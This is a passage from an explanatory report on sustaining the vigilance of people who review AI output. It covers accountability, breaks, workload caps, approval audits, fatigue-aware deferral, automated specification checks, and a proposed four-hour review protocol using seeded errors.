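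Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent participants accepted more of the wrong posts. Complacency did not significantly predict whether they accepted correct posts. This is encouraging, because if accountability only made people stricter, they would have rejected correct posts too.

The six experiments provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt. People who generally take more care may both feel more accountable and be less complacent, whatever instructions they read. In the experiments with accept-or-reject decisions, felt accountability had no significant direct relationship with accepting wrong outputs. It was related only indirectly, through complacency. Participants were also role-playing, so they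 didn't risk losing a real customer or job.

More complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output when they imagined work that depended closely on a team, but complacency made no difference when they imagined working alone. This suggests making one person, not a group, responsible for each verdict. More complacent participants also tended to trust wrong output more when the employer judged people on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results.

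Judging reviewers on results is difficult when faults stay hidden. A reviewer may never learn of a silent defect they approved, though they would hear about an obvious one the same day. Planting known errors in the work would give every reviewer some results to be judged on. Holding reviewers accountable would still be unfair unless they had the time and authority to reject work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that the person who reviews an output should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A programmer who has to close 20 tasks a day, for example, has a strong reason to find nothing wrong with the agent's code. Both proposals are untested, but the second is easy to try.

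### Breaks, rotation and workload

EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review, a precaution with little evidence to support it. Buser and colleagues tested the limit with a 60-minute simulated task. One group of screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and another worked without breaks. Performance did not fall in either group, and the breaks made no difference.

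A high workload may impair reviewers more than a long session does. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study at working checkpoints in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Simulated screening has no queue of passengers, which might explain why performance didn't fall during an hour of it. If so, reducing a reviewer's growing backlog may help more than giving them a rest.

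Neither study lasted four hours. The mammogram experts worked for about two hours without a measurable drop in cancer detection, but they chose their own pace and breaks. A mandatory break is therefore a reasonable precaution, but its benefit to accuracy is unproven. A 10-minute break every hour also cuts reviewing time by a sixth.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and dividing long or high-stakes work among several people. Airports already do something similar, and screeners at the one in the seeding study moved between four positions about every 20 minutes. Switching to unaided work could also give reviewers some of the practice they need to maintain their skills, but they work more slowly without AI and have to get used to each new task.

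A workload cap limits how many outputs one person may approve in a session. No experiment on AI review has established where to set it, but a manager can start from how long a careful review takes. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect, including the time to fix it. At that pace, a reviewer can finish about 16 outputs in three hours, while a quota of 60 would leave only three minutes for each.

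### Auditing long runs of approvals

A long run of approvals may mean that a reviewer has stopped checking. If someone normally rejects 10% of outputs, the chance of 40 approvals in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But if the AI has improved and only 2% of outputs now deserve rejection, the chance is about 45%. The run is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has stopped checking.

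High rates of agreement present the same problem. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an audit in Spain that found police officers followed a tool's assessment of domestic-violence risk 95% of the time. They may have done so because the tool was reliable enough to justify it, or because they had stopped judging the risk for themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching several signals together: whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, whether review time fails to rise when the work gets more complex, whether the reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may change their behavior to look good on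 the measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave the window open longer without reading more carefully.

Rechecking a sample is harder to game. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's verdicts, rechecks approvals picked at random. If they recheck 60 and find no faults, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that at most 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, of all approvals are faulty. That assumes the second reviewer catches every fault. If they catch only 60% of faults, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (60 × 0.6), or about 8%.

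Rechecking 60 outputs at 11 minutes each takes 11 hours. A team with few reviewers might therefore recheck a small sample routinely and do a full audit only when the seeded errors or the signals suggest a problem.

### Assigning cases by accumulated fatigue

Some researchers want software to decide when a person is too tired for another case. In "learning to defer", a program decides whether the AI or a person should answer each case. Most versions assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built one that also counts how many cases the person has already handled. They trained it by trial and error to get as many right answers as possible while keeping the person's share of the cases within set limits.

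The fatigue in the experiments was simulated. Accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then falls according to:

Accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ [1 + e^(k(n − m))]

Here n is the number of cases the person has handled, m is the point at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, the peak is 100%, the base is 70%, k is 0.1 and m is 37.5% of the session's cases. With 200 cases, m is 75. Accuracy is about 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the program gains little by sending this person an average case after the 75th.

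On four sets of images, the method was more accurate than earlier methods that gave AI the same share of cases. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it shows little about how real people tire, because every simulated person tired according to this kind of curve. The person in this example would have dropped to 70% well before the 200th case, whereas the mammogram experts showed no measurable decline in detection over that many cases.

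The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in review. Every case is equally tiring, and the simulated person recovers only between sessions, so the software could not learn when to schedule a break. The simulated person answers without seeing the AI's answer, so neither anchoring nor automation bias can occur.

The larger problem for oversight is that Zhang and colleagues let the AI decide the late cases. This makes sense when the goal is accuracy, but it removes the human check on those cases. An organisation that needs a person to check every case could use the same idea to pass difficult ones to a colleague who has just started their shift. It would first have to measure its own reviewers' decline, which it could do with seeded errors if it pooled enough sessions.

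### Leaving the checks to machines

Machines can take over many checks, and they don't tire. Automatic tests can run a program on thousands of inputs, and a proof checker can confirm that a program meets a formal specification in every case the specification covers. The person then has to judge whether the specification matches what they meant, which the capture the flag experiments showed is hard for people.

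In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) show how a translation from English into a formal check can go wrong. A programmer writes that an item inserted at a valid position in a list will end up at that position, and a language model turns this into a formal check. One plausible-sounding version covers only positions "less than the size" of the list. It leaves out insertion at the very end, where the position equals the size, so code that failed only there would pass the check.

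The Monty tool generates several translations and runs tests to see which ones hold for the code. A language model then describes each translation in English and compares the description with the original. If two plausible versions remain, the tool finds a specific case where they differ, which in the paper's example is inserting an empty value, and prompts the programmer to say what should happen. That is probably easier to answer than whether a line of logic is correct.

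On one set of tasks, Monty raised the share of correct translations from a small model from 75% to 91.6%. About one in 12 was still wrong, and a machine would enforce a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct translation answered the questions in place of a programmer, so the results do not show how often real people would answer correctly.

Machine checks also change which faults reach the reviewer. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are faulty and automatic tests remove eight of them. Two of the remaining 92 are faulty, or about 2%, and both are silent defects. Users are much safer, but the remaining faults are harder for the reviewer to spot, and their rarity makes each one even easier to miss (the prevalence effect). Seeded errors should therefore be ones that pass the automatic tests, because a reviewer who catches 90% of the faults a machine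 would have stopped may still miss most of the others.

### A protocol for a four-hour session

The following protocol combines these measures, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is designed for work such as code review, where each output takes about 11 minutes. The block length is a guess, since no study of AI review has compared different lengths.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Read a briefing on the AI's recent error rate and typical faults, and on one's own catch rate and calibration |
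| 10–55 | Review up to four outputs |
| 55–65 | Break |
| 65–110 | Review up to four outputs |
| 110–120 | Break |
| 120–165 | Review up to four outputs without any AI assistance |
| 165–175 | Break |
| 175–220 | Review up to four outputs |
| 220–240 | Go through the results and hand over doubtful cases |

Automatic tests run before the session, so that the reviewer sees only outputs that passed. During the session, these rules apply:

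- The reviewer starts each output by writing down what it is supposed to do and one case that would expose a mistake, then tries that case.
- AI assistance, where the protocol allows it, provides evidence without a verdict.
- The reviewer records a verdict and a confidence from 50% to 100% before seeing any verdict from an AI. Their name stays on it.
- Two of the 16 outputs contain seeded errors, at random positions. The reviewer learns the results at the next break, not straight away, so that hearing nothing after a verdict doesn't suggest that the output was fine. The organisation removes the seeded errors before anyone uses the work.
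- A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first verdict, examines every output on which the reviewer and the AI disagree, those with the lowest corrected confidence, and two approvals picked at random.

The organisation uses the Brier score to compare reviewers' stated confidence with the seeded errors, the second reviewer's findings and any faults that emerge later. Once it has a few hundred results, it weights them to match the real share of faults and uses them to correct each reviewer's stated confidence. It occasionally adds outputs known to be good to estimate the false-alarm rate.

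The protocol takes a lot of time. In a four-hour session, the reviewer spends an hour on briefings, breaks and results and reviews only 14 real outputs, and the second reviewer's time is extra. That may be worthwhile for software that controls medical equipment but not for a draft newsletter. At two seeded errors per session, one reviewer needs 25 sessions to reach the 50 in the audit example, while five reviewers can reach that total together in five sessions each. A team that has time for only part of the protocol should keep the seeded errors, because without them it would have trouble telling whether the other measures are working.
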